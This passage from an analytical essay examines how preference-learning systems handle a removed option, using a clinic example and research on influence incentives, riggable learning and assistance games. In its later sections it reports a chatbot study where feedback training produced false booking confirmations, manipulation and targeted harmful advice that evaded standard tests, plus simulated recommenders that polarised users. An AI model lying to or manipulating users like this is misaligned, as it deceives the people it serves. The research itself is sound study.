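The formula can give wrong results even when the list is correct. It assumes that the relative odds of two options stay the same whatever else is on the list. Xu, Dong and colleagues show in *RLHF and IIA* (2024) that near-duplicates break this assumption. Suppose that 60 percent of patients prefer chat and 40 percent prefer a doctor, but the clinic lists the doctor and two almost identical chat services. The patients who prefer chat split evenly between the two services, so each service gets 30 percent of the choices and the doctor gets 40 percent. A learner that uses the formula then ranks the doctor first.

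Xu and colleagues used a language model to simulate people's choices between chatbot answers, and produced this error in a reward model trained on those choices. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of tests when it was trained on pairs, but did worse than chance when it was trained on sets of four in which three answers came from the more popular chatbot.

### When nobody recorded the list

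The clinic can easily avoid the basic mistake, because its own system closed the booking page and can log the date. A company that buys the booking records later may see only a long series of chats. Economists have studied such hidden option sets since the 1970s. According to *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), the usual way of inferring preferences from choices fails when the options are unknown. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the list alone determines the choice, so the choice reveals nothing about preferences.

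People seem to make some allowance for limited options from an early age. In *Young children infer preferences from a single action* (2016), three- and four-year-olds who saw someone take the worse of two toys were more likely to think the person preferred it, but not if something had constrained the choice. *The Role of Alternatives in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices* suggests that constraints may be easier to miss when they never change. A record that begins after the closure has this problem because it contains no sign that anyone ever saw a doctor.

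A learner can allow for constraints it is unsure about. *Estimating hospital choices when the true choice set is unknown* deals with patients whose insurance may not cover every local hospital, and gives each listed hospital some probability of being unavailable. Suppose the learner at the clinic likewise assigns a 10 percent chance that in-person booking was closed throughout. After three chats, the odds for B are about 7 to 1 instead of 403 to 1. After twenty, they fall below 2 to 1. Even a patient who preferred chat would probably have booked a doctor at least once by then if she could, so the unbroken run of chats is evidence of a closure. This protection depends on assuming that people sometimes pick what they like less. If the learner assumes Ana almost always picks what she prefers, it will need a much longer run of chats to detect a closure.

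*Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) shows that records of the same people's choices over time can reveal both the hidden lists and the preferences, if the records are long enough or there are relatively few possible lists. In data on breakfast cereal purchases, Aguiar and Kashaev found that ignoring hidden lists can bias estimates of what people like. Their approach might help if in-person booking were open to some patients or in some months, but it could not recover preferences for a doctor whom no patient in the records could ever book.

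Recent work on AI systems has found the same limit in several ways. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats the pair of chatbot answers that a person compares like a treatment in a medical trial, and her choice like the outcome. Her potential choices are those she would make for each pair she might have seen. Researchers can estimate them without further assumptions only if every pair has some chance of appearing, a condition known as positivity. After the closure, patients can no longer choose between the doctor and the chat, so positivity fails for that pair however many patients join the clinic.

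A system can learn something about how people value a removed option from the features it shares with the remaining ones. If Ana can still choose between a phone call and a chat, her choices are evidence of how much she values talking to someone, and therefore indirect evidence of how she would rank a visit. They don't show how much she values anything that only a visit provides, such as a physical examination.

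*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of this limit. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records but call for different actions. A procedure that uses only the records behaves the same way in both, so its probabilities of acting correctly in each world add up to at most one, and it must fail at least half the time in at least one of them. Hypotheses A and B are two such worlds when the records contain only forced chats. Reliable statements from the person, an intervention, or a justified assumption can rule out one of the worlds.

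In a related result, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that someone who misperceives the outcomes of their choices in a fixed way behaves exactly like an unbiased person in a world with different outcomes. An observer who sees only their choices cannot tell the two apart, even with an endless record. So an observer could have the right list of options and still not know whether Ana's choices reflect what chat does for her or how she perceives it.

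### Using what Ana did before

Only the records from before the closure show choices between visits and chats. If Ana booked ten visits while both services were open, a learner that has the correct list of options for each choice reaches odds of e^20 in favour of A, and chats after the closure do not change those odds. If a learner instead treats both services as still open, each later chat cancels the evidence from one visit. Its odds are even after ten chats, and the eleventh makes B more likely.

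Old preferences may not predict new behaviour very well, though. Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021), in *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*, studied six American hospitals that closed after an earthquake, two tornadoes and Hurricane Sandy. They fitted eight standard models to records from before the closures and predicted where the closed hospitals' patients would go instead. All eight underestimated how many patients would go to the most popular substitutes. The shortfall grew by 3.5 to 4.3 percentage points for every ten-point increase in a substitute's true share.

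Part of the reason may be that patients of the closed hospitals disliked travelling more than other people in the area did. Allowing for such differences between patients improved the predictions by 20 to 25 percent. Some doctors had also moved to other hospitals, and patients may have followed them. More flexible methods do not remove the difficulty. *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?* (2021), by the same economists, found that machine-learning models predicted patients' choices better than standard ones, but their advantage shrank after closures changed the options.

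Those studies concern the options that remained, while the pandemic provides evidence about an option that went away and came back, in-person visits. Caruso, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing service usage and protective factors in a pediatric psychiatry clinic*, report that 7 percent of visits to one American clinic were remote in the months before the pandemic. The share rose to 100 percent in March 2020 and was 48.2 percent by September 2022, when families could come in again. A learner that relied on the pre-pandemic records would have greatly underestimated this last figure, and one that relied on records from the closure would have greatly overestimated it.

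In other services, the remote share of visits fell most of the way back to its earlier level. *Temporal Trends and Sociodemographic Differences in Telemedicine Utilization, 2019–2024*, which covers many medical specialties, reports a remote share of around 1 percent before the pandemic, 17 percent in April 2020 and 4 to 6 percent from 2022 onwards. Older data was a much better guide for these services. None of these figures measures preference alone, because clinicians also influence how a visit takes place and the risk of infection changed over the period. But they are good reason for the clinic to give Ana's old bookings less weight as they age.

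### Asking about the missing option

The clinic could ask Ana which service she would choose if both were open. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a way to aim such questions at whatever earlier data failed to cover. In one of its examples, a person teaches a robot to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close the cup passes to people. A standard learner starts from everything it inferred from the lesson, including the errors, and uses its first questions to correct them. The paper's method instead lets the robot keep its conclusions where the teaching was reliable, start afresh where it was not, and then ask the questions that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. In simulations, this did up to 30.8 percent better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. At the clinic, a similar learner would keep what it had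 learned from real choices, reset its estimate about the doctor to one half, and ask about that.

How the clinic describes the options may matter more than how much it knows about Ana's past. In tests of AI shopping agents, *Beyond expert users* (2026) found no significant benefit from giving the agents a user's earlier ratings. But when the researchers replaced one agent's product descriptions with ones that mentioned every feature in the catalogue, the accuracy of the agent and user together rose from 36 to 46 percent.

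Answers to hypothetical questions also depend heavily on the terms of each option. Predmore, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Patient Preferences for Telehealth in Post–COVID-19 Pandemic Health Care*, asked 2,080 American adults how they would like to see a doctor about a problem that was not an emergency. Of these, 53.0 percent preferred an in-person visit, 20.9 percent preferred a video visit, and the rest had no preference or did not know. When asked to imagine that their preferred kind of visit cost $30 and the other kind $10, about half of those who had preferred to go in person kept their choice, but only 18.9 percent of those who had preferred video did. A clinic that asked "doctor or chat?" without mentioning price or waiting time would not know which comparison its patients had made.

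People who had recently used video were also much more likely to prefer it (31.4 percent, compared with 12.2 percent of the others). As in the free-choice experiments, this does not necessarily mean that using video changed their minds.

Some answers may not express a preference at all, because people sometimes give opinions they do not hold. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent raters from data on harmful chatbot answers, and the majority verdict flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. They recommend repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the options.

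These checks would catch a patient who answers at random, but not one who always takes the question to be about the services currently on offer, as Ana may have done with the questionnaire. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who consistently understands a question differently from the researchers can pass every test of consistency. The checks would also miss a patient who consistently plays down what she has lost, as people did in the experiments on sour grapes. The clinic could partly address the misunderstanding by describing both services in full and saying that it is considering bringing visits back, but patients who want visits may then exaggerate how much they want them.

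### Reopening for a trial

Reopening the removed option for a trial lets Ana make a real choice instead of answering a hypothetical question. If she books the doctor three times while chat is also open, the learner that started with a probability of one half for A reaches odds of 403 to 1 in favor of A. A trial is the most direct way to restore the missing comparison, but what the learner can conclude from it depends on which service she picks.

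In *Patient Loyalty in Hospital Choice*, Irace (2018) examined three New York hospitals that closed temporarily after Hurricane Sandy. Patients who needed care during the closure tended to stay with the hospital they used in the meantime, and were less likely to return to their old one after it reopened than similar patients who had not needed care. They may have stayed because moving medical records takes effort, comparing hospitals is hard, and a familiar place feels safer, so their staying does not show that the new hospital is better. For heart surgery, Irace estimates that expected deaths would be 3 percent lower if past use did not influence patients' choice of hospital.

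Suppose hypothesis A is true, but going back to the doctor requires new forms and a search for old records, which together lower the value of a visit to Ana by 3 points. A visit is then worth −1 to her for now and a chat 0, so by the formula she picks chat 73 percent of the time. Even with both services open, a learner that ignored this effort would repeat the original mistake and count every chat as evidence of more than 7 to 1 for B.

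Biechy and colleagues identify another reason someone might not return. In their model, a person who discounts disappointing experiences can settle on a worse option and stay with it forever. They prove that an observer can detect this bias by making the chosen option fail several times in a row, because an unbiased person would give up on it. Sabotaging Ana's chats to run this test would be indefensible. It would also be useless while chat is her only option, because she has nothing to switch to.

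If Ana returns to the doctor despite the effort, the clinic has good evidence that she wants to. If she stays with chat, the clinic should make returning easier before drawing a conclusion, for example by transferring her records and offering her the first appointment. The clinic could also have kept in-person booking open for a randomly chosen group of patients from the start. Those patients would never have had to switch back, but their choices would show what patients want on average rather than what Ana wants.

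## How removing an option can come to look like the best policy

Suppose the booking system at Ana's clinic has the right list of options for every choice, so it never treats a closed service as open. Suppose it also has an exact measure of how much she values a visit or a chat each week. It may still close in-person booking, because the closure changes what she values and the system's score depends on what she values.

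### A model in which preferences respond to the system

Carroll and colleagues describe such situations with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a standard model for machines that learn by trial and error. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores every step. The dynamic version has a family of reward functions, one for each value of θ, and its rule for what happens next covers θ as well:

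T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to θ′ when the system takes action a. At the clinic, s records whether booking is open and how long it has been closed, and θ records how Ana currently rates the two services. Carroll and colleagues let θ cover anything that affects a person's ratings, including beliefs and moods, because methods for learning reward functions cannot reliably separate these from preferences. So Ana's θ changes both if she talks herself out of wanting a doctor and if she discovers that chat is better than she thought.

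Several reward functions could now score the same week, so the designers have to choose one. The real-time objective uses the one that the person has at that moment:

U = Σ R(s(t), a(t), s(t+1); θ(t)), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

H is the horizon, the number of steps that count towards the total. A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation, and the best policy by this objective is the one with the highest expected total. The objective is appealing because nobody seems better placed to rate a week than the person living through it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise total clicks in effect use this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. They also examine objectives that use earlier, later or hypothetical preferences instead.

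In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He becomes a conspiracy theorist if it shows them, and stops being one if it does nothing.

| Bob's rating of each action | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| As he is at first | 10 | −100 |
| As a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing the theories earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and showing them earns 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to show Bob conspiracy theories every time, even though he would have objected to them all at the start.

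Carroll and colleagues argue that giving Bob a first rating far below −100, to reflect how bad he finds the change, would not solve the problem, because the later Bob could raise his own ratings to outweigh it, and each could keep adjusting in response to the other without end. They also apply the same numbers to a different case, in which an app nudges Diana to get off the couch. When she is tired she does not want nudges, but once she is energised she wants them even for times when she will be tired. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would not mind this. So the fact that an objective favours changing someone does not show that it favours something bad, and judging the closure requires more than its total rating.

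Bob loses no options, but another of their examples, based on the cooking game Overcooked, is more like the clinic. A person and a robot make soup together, and the person can either put onions in pots or fetch plates and deliver the soup. Besides the game's score, the person gets up to one point for each onion or plate, depending on how much they like that job. Doing a job makes them like it more. Each onion moves θ, the weight they put on onions, halfway towards 1, and each plate halves it.

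A soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who loves handling onions can earn two more points per soup than someone who loves handling plates. If a person starts out caring only about plates, the robot can raise the total by blocking the plates until the person gives up and fetches onions. After three onions, the person's preference for onions, θ, has risen from 0 to 0.875. Carroll and colleagues calculate this result assuming that delays carry no penalty, and do not test it on people.

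### The closure in numbers

In the clinic example, suppose Ana rates a week with a visit at 10 and a week with a chat at 2. A doctor is free in four weeks out of ten. While booking is open, the system gives her a visit in those weeks and a chat in the others, so her average rating is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2.

If the system closes in-person booking, she gets a chat every week. She still rates the chats at 2 for the first five weeks. Then she adjusts, and from the sixth week she rates a chat at 7 and a visit at 3. The numbers are invented, but in this example her ratings are sincere and the system reads them correctly.

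Open booking earns 5.2 points a week, or 5.2H over H weeks. A closure earns 2 points a week for the first five weeks and 7 a week after that, so if it lasts longer than five weeks it earns 7H − 25 in total. After 13 weeks the closure is still behind, by 66 points to 67.6. After 14 weeks it is ahead, by 73 to 72.8, and its lead then grows by 1.8 points a week. A system that maximises Ana's real-time ratings over a year will therefore close in-person booking on the first day.

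The result depends heavily on what happens to her rating of chat:

| Ana's ratings from the sixth week | Total for the closure | When the closure overtakes open booking |
|---|---|---|
| Chat 7, visit 3 | 7H − 25 | Week 14 |
| Chat 6, visit 3 | 6H − 20 | Week 26 |
| Chat 5, visit 3 | 5H − 15 | Never |
| Chat 2, visit 0 | 2H | Never |

With chat at 5, Ana prefers it to a visit and might well say so on a questionnaire. But closing the clinic never raises her average satisfaction, which was 5.2 a week while it was open. A reversed preference is therefore not enough to make closure the best policy. She has to become more satisfied without the doctor than she was when she could see one some of the time.

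The findings on poverty, where satisfaction hardly recovered, look like the bottom row. The people who asked for a human listener and found the chatbot more supportive than they had expected look more like the top rows. But Ana already uses chat in six weeks out of ten, so lack of experience does not easily explain her low rating. The example assumes that she comes to like chat more only once the doctor has gone.

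Without that assumption, the clinic would have a better policy than closure. If a better chat service raised her rating of chat to 7 and left her rating of a visit at 10, open booking would average 8.2, more than any closure in the table. The result also depends on doctors being scarce. If a doctor were free in more than five weeks out of eight, open booking would average more than 7, and the closure in the top row would never catch up. Closure is most attractive where the service is already poor and losing it is what makes people content with the alternative.

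### When sour grapes alone is enough

Elster thought that adaptation usually lowers the value of the lost option without changing the value of the remaining one. The bottom row of the table shows this case. A system that adds up ratings has no reason to close anything here, because Ana has stopped missing the doctor but gets only 2 a week.

Other scoring methods do reward this kind of adaptation. Suppose the system tries to minimise refused requests. While booking is open, Ana asks for a doctor every week, and the system has to refuse her in six weeks out of ten. After the closure, she asks five more times, is refused each time and stops asking. By the ninth week, open booking would have produced 5.4 refusals on average, compared with 5 under the closure. Because she has stopped asking, the closure will produce no more refusals, even though she is no happier with chat than before.

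A clinic might combine the two measures by subtracting k points from Ana's ratings for every refusal. Open booking then averages 5.2 − 0.6k a week, and the closure settles at 2. If k is greater than about 5.3, the closure eventually comes out ahead, and at k = 8 it does so from the 26th week. The designers would add the penalty to make the system more responsive to patients, and it would do that if the system could reduce refusals only by finding more doctors.

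A learner that works from choices can make the same mistake without any penalty. In the Boltzmann formula, adding the same number to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so choices reveal only the differences between rewards, and the designers have to decide where zero is. Suppose they set the average of the two services to zero each time they update the estimate. Before the closure, the learner records a visit as +4 and a chat as −4, and open booking averages −0.8 a week. After Ana's rating of a visit has fallen to 0, with chat still at 2, the learner records a chat as +1. The closure falls 16 points behind open booking in its first five weeks, then gains 1.8 points a week and overtakes it in week 14, just as it did when Ana really came to like chat.

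Ratings can also rise without any change in what Ana would choose. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before she is influenced, and at 25 and 20 afterwards. She rates inaction five points higher both times, but the real-time objective favours influence at every step except the last, because influence keeps her in the condition where she rates both options higher.

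The earlier example based on Sen's work, in which Ana's expectations fell, is close to this. Her satisfaction rose from 6 before the clinic closed to 7 afterward, although she would have chosen the open clinic at either date. Anyone who uses these figures to defend the closure has to assume that a point on Ana's scale measures the same thing before and after it. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute that assumption.

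### Why a long enough horizon favours the change

Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 is a result about the real-time objective in a simple class of cases, with a finite number of states and only two reward functions, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after the influence. The outcome of every action is certain, a particular action in a particular state causes the change, and the person never changes back.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average reward per step from following policy π, starting in state s with reward function θ. Let s₁ be the state just after the influence, and Π₀ the set of policies that never cause it. The theorem's condition is that some policy π satisfies

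r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum is over all π₀ in Π₀ and ε is a positive number. If so, then for every sufficiently long horizon, all the policies that are best by the real-time objective change the person's reward function. Doing so is then an influence incentive, since the person would have stayed at θ₀ had the system done nothing.

The proof compares a one-time loss with a steady gain. Carroll and colleagues build a policy that brings about the change as quickly as possible and then follows π. The loss along the way is fixed, so its effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. In the long run, the policies that avoid the influence do worse by more than ε per step. Because there are only finitely many of these policies, the new policy does better than all of them beyond some horizon.

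The clinic fits the theorem if the doctors' free weeks follow a fixed rota and Ana never changes back. Closing loses 3.2 points a week for five weeks, or 16 points in total. It then gains 1.8 points a week, which makes up the 16 points in just under nine more weeks.

A "sufficiently long" horizon may be very long, though. If Ana's rating of chat rose only to 5.21, the condition would hold, but the closure would take about 1,600 weeks, or more than 30 years, to become the better policy. The theorem also concerns the best policy, which a real system may never find. It gives a condition under which long horizons create the incentive, but it doesn't show that short ones prevent it.

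### How far ahead the system plans

Shortening the horizon helps in the basic example. A system that counts only the next five weeks cannot gain from Ana's adjustment, because her ratings have not changed by then. One that counts 13 weeks could gain from it, but not enough to make removing the option look best. Carroll and colleagues describe both effects, and add that short horizons can also hide later costs. In their example, clickbait gets a recommender system more clicks today but makes users distrust it afterwards, so the system serves clickbait if it looks only one step ahead but not if it looks further.

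The clinic could face both problems at once. Suppose chat misses illnesses that a doctor would have caught, and Ana finds out after 40 weeks and her rating falls to 1. By then a permanent closure has earned 255 points and open booking 208, and the closure stays ahead through week 51. The closure therefore scores higher over any horizon from 14 to 51 weeks, and lower over any shorter or longer one. Carroll and colleagues construct a similar case in which influence is best only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and a contrived one in which it is best for every odd horizon and no even one. So there is no general rule that designers should plan further ahead or less far.

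The result also depends on whether the horizon is a fixed period or a window that moves forward. Suppose the system looks ten weeks ahead and makes a new plan each week. With booking open, closing would earn 45 points over the ten weeks and staying open would earn 52, so the system never closes the service. Then a burst pipe shuts the consulting rooms for two weeks. When the rooms are ready again, Ana is only three weeks from adjusting. Staying closed would now earn 3 × 2 + 7 × 7 = 55 points, while reopening would still earn 52, so the system keeps the rooms closed. If the repair had taken one week, staying closed would have earned 50, and the system would have reopened them.

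A system that chooses one action at a time may still have a long horizon. Carroll and colleagues discuss recommender systems that pick each item separately, without planning later picks, but rank the items by a prediction of some long-term result, such as how long the user's session will last. If engineers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain its predictor on the results, they are carrying out a known procedure for finding the best long-term policy. With good enough predictions and a stable environment, the procedure arrives at the policy that a system planning the whole session would choose. Real services only roughly meet those conditions, but a booking system that picks this week's action with the highest predicted satisfaction over the coming year still has a one-year horizon.

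### Keeping a closure that nobody planned

So far the system has closed the service to get the later ratings, but it can also come to endorse a closure without that plan. Suppose the manager closed in-person booking last year to save money, and the clinic installs the system only after Ana has adjusted, so the system has had no influence on her. It finds that she rates a chat at 7 and a visit at 3, and considers whether to reopen in-person booking.

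If the system reopened booking and gave her a visit whenever a doctor was free, as before, her weeks would average 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.4. Leaving booking closed earns 7, so the system leaves it closed, and would do so even if it looked only one week ahead. A short horizon can stop a system from starting a closure like this one, but it doesn't lead the system to reverse a closure already in place.

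If Ana could choose for herself, she would pick chat every week, so reopening would also earn 7, and any cost of reopening would make it the worse policy. If her old preferences returned, open booking would again average only 5.2. Reopening would clearly win if she valued visits at 10 again and kept her new liking for chat, since the average would then be 8.2. But the system's records begin after the closure, so they include no patient who got the doctor back.

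This system has no influence incentive as Carroll and colleagues define it. They compare the best policies with what would happen if the system did nothing, in which case booking would stay closed. The definition is sensible for asking what a system has caused, but it leaves out systems that make a harmful change permanent. Kanwal and Tran's model separates the actions an algorithm chooses from the structure of the interaction, which designers and institutions set. At this clinic, the manager changed the structure, the patients adjusted to it, and the algorithm's ordinary choices now keep it in place.

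The closure could also spread. Suppose the clinic has ten branches, and a flood closed in-person booking at one of them two years ago. In last year's records, the average rating is 7 at that branch and 5.2 at the others. If a system trained on those records attributes the difference to the closure, it will recommend closing in-person booking everywhere. The records do not include the five bad weeks, so even a cautious calculation would leave out that harm. The flood was an accident, and the people who wrote the objective did not intend to influence what patients want.

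### Steering what the system learns

Armstrong and colleagues examine a related problem, in which a system gains from steering what it learns even if nobody's preferences change. In their example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent, and success as a banker is worth 10 while success as a doctor is worth 1. Whether the child can gain by choosing which parent to ask depends on what the parents would say.

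If the parents are sure to agree, Armstrong and colleagues call the learning process uninfluenceable. In such a process, the world alone determines which reward function is right, and the learner's actions affect only what it finds out about that function.

A process is unriggable, which is a weaker condition, if the learner's actions cannot shift the result on average. In symbols, with h for a complete history of actions and observations, and E[R | h] for the average reward function the learner ends up with after h, the quantity

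Σ P(h | π) · E[R | h]

has to be the same for every policy π. This holds if each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. Asking the mother gives a half chance of "banker", and so does asking the father. Yet the process is not uninfluenceable, because when the parents would disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the answer.

If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the average depends on which parent the child asks, so the process is riggable. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents by trial and error on a grid of twelve squares containing the parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, and the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

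| What the parents would say | What the agent learned to do | Score by its own measure | Score by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor (riggable) | ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both doctor (riggable) | ask nobody, take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Independent and equally likely (unriggable) | ask the father, who is nearer, and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 |
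| Sure to agree, either answer equally likely (uninfluenceable) | ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the agent could have gone straight to the money for 9.9, but its reward function counts as settled only once it has heard the answer. The result in the second row is worse. An agent that has asked nobody gives each career a weight of one half, so taking the money is worth 5 points before the step penalty. Asking would remove those points, so the agent learns not to ask. The clinic's system would behave the same way if it scored unsurveyed patients as half in favour of chat and expected a survey to go against chat.

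A riggable process can even lead a learner to do something that is worse by every reward function it might adopt. If asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty like this, but that policy can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and gets a reward for that side's win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it gets a point when its opponent wins. Each colour still has a half chance of being the rewarded one, so the process remains unriggable, but the agent does best by swapping because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

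The same thing would happen at the clinic if half the patients preferred each service and closing one reversed every patient's preference. Patients who had preferred the closed service would come to prefer the other (sour grapes), and the rest would come to prefer the closed one (reactance). Surveys before and after the closure would give the same average answer, but the system would learn opposite preferences for each patient.

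If rigging and adaptation occur together, closing booking outscores keeping it open sooner. Suppose the system sends Ana one questionnaire, at a time it chooses, and scores the whole period by her answer. If it asks her at the start, its best policy is to keep booking open, which scores 5.2 a week. If it closes booking and asks her in the sixth week, every week counts as a 7, including the five that she rated at 2 while they were happening. Over six weeks, closure scores 42 points against 31.2 for open booking, so it no longer needs 14 weeks to score higher.

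Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by tying it to what the learner would have found under some fixed policy, but designers then have to choose that policy. They also warn that a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is a problem for the clinic, whose staff would surely want to be able to correct the system after installing it.

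### If the system treats preferences as a fixed unknown

Many researchers who work on value learning would object that they already have a design without this incentive. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists its three principles: the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Researchers call models built on these principles assistance games. The paperclip game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is one, and it keeps the person's θ fixed from the start, as does the standard form set out in *AssistanceZero* (2025).

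Such an assistant has nothing to gain from changing Ana, because in its model she cannot change. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to her rating a visit at 10 and a chat at 2, and 0.1 to her rating a visit at 3 and a chat at 7. Open booking then has an expected value of about 5.2 a week, and closure has 2.5. The assistant keeps booking open as long as the probability of the first possibility is above one third. It also cannot plan to change its own estimate, because a learner that updates correctly on a fixed fact expects, on average, to end up with the estimate it has now, whatever it does. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable.

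This is a good answer to the charge that the assistant would close the service in order to change Ana, but only if the assistant actually chooses its actions by planning with a fixed θ. A system that learns by trial and error from patients' ratings does not plan this way, and it can still learn to close the service if closures led to higher ratings.

The answer also does not protect Ana once something else has changed her. If the manager closes booking and she adjusts, she sincerely rates chats at 7. Because the assistant treats θ as fixed, it can only conclude that she was probably that kind of patient all along. Its probability that she prefers the doctor falls below one third, so it recommends leaving booking closed.

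Letting preferences vary over time does not by itself solve this. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly, and the person can have a different preference in every round. They prove that the two can learn, without coordinating in advance, to earn an average reward that over many rounds comes close to at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. But all the preferences have to be fixed before the first round, so nothing the assistant does can affect them.

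Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show what can happen without that condition, using a game in which a person has only two signals to tell an assistant which of three possible preferences applies. The pair scores a point if the assistant gets it right. An opponent who picks each preference after studying the earlier rounds can keep their expected score at or below one half per round. The best fixed pair of strategies would have averaged at least two thirds, so the expected shortfall averages at least a sixth of a point per round, however many rounds they play.

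The opponent in this proof tries to defeat the pair. Patients who adjust to a closure do not, and they may become easier to serve. The result therefore shows that the guarantee needs its assumption, but not that an assistant would fail at Ana's clinic. A more important weakness there is that the measure compares the assistant with the best strategies for the preferences people actually had in each round. If closing a service made every patient content with chat, an assistant that then gave them all chats would score very well, because the comparison takes their new preferences as given.

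## What has been seen in recommender systems and chatbots

A real system may never find the policy that scores best in theory, and real people may not change in the way the model assumes. Most of the evidence on both points comes from recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, and from chatbots. In the full loop, a system narrows what people can do, their preferences move, the system learns from the result, and its training rewards the change. Most studies with real people test only one or two of these four steps.

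### Simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender whose users adapt to it. At each step, a user sees a list of items and picks one. The user's preferences then shift towards ones that are easier to satisfy with the items they expect to see. The team trained one recommender to maximise engagement over the whole interaction and another to maximise it one step at a time.

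The far-sighted recommender earned more engagement than the short-sighted one, 7.49 compared with 5.71, by moving users away from their initial preferences and into a region where their choices were less random. Measured by those initial preferences, it scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one scored 1.99. The team then added a training reward for serving both users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The far-sighted recommender's engagement fell to 5.28, and its score by initial preferences rose to 6.21.

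All four links are present in this simulation, but the researchers built in the second one themselves. They also designed the simulation so that the system would benefit from changing users, and they acknowledge that this isn't true of every real setting.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender by trial and error to collect clicks on political articles. It recommended 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side gradually made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75 percent chance.

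The trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of a session identifying which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed them the other side's articles, and after that mostly their own side's. It showed centrists, whom it could not change, articles that matched their existing taste. A crude policy not designed to polarise anyone got about as many clicks, but repeated training runs kept producing the polarising policy. A system may therefore learn to change people even when it gains very little by doing so. Unlike Ana, who changes because of what she has lost, these users change because of what they see.

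### A chatbot that could not make the booking

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

One of their tasks resembles Ana's situation. A user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool fails, and only the chatbot can see the failure. Users tend to give bad ratings to a chatbot that admits the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that it had made the booking. Sometimes it tried to make the user want the trip less, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings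 but learned to talk users out of them.

Training thus rewarded the chatbot for disparaging something the user could not have, as the fox in the fable disparages the grapes he cannot reach. However, the chatbot had not caused the failure, and the researchers measured ratings but not how much the simulated users still wanted to travel.

In a task modelled on therapy, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour even when only 2 percent of users rewarded it. It recognised those users from hints in their background and treated the rest properly, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change. The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, because in theory longer horizons make manipulation more attractive. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. The experiment therefore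 supports the claim that training can reward influence, but not that planning further ahead makes this worse.

### Recommenders and real users

Researchers still disagree about whether recommenders narrow what real people choose. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reviews experiments with conflicting results. Some find that recommendations lead individuals to explore more but concentrate demand overall, the paradox in the title of *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026). Others find that recommendations steer people towards similar items, or that the variety of what people listen to falls over time. Even a clear fall in variety would not show that people had come to want less of it, because a shorter list of options can cause the same fall.

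*SimUSER* (2025) tests directly whether narrower options change preferences, but with language models instead of people. A recommender offered 50 simulated users only action and horror films. They tended to rate those genres higher and very different genres lower, especially after scrolling through more than 20 pages. We would expect the same from people who had adapted. But a language model may have learned from its training text that people come to like what they see often, so the simulation could show this effect even if people would not react this way.

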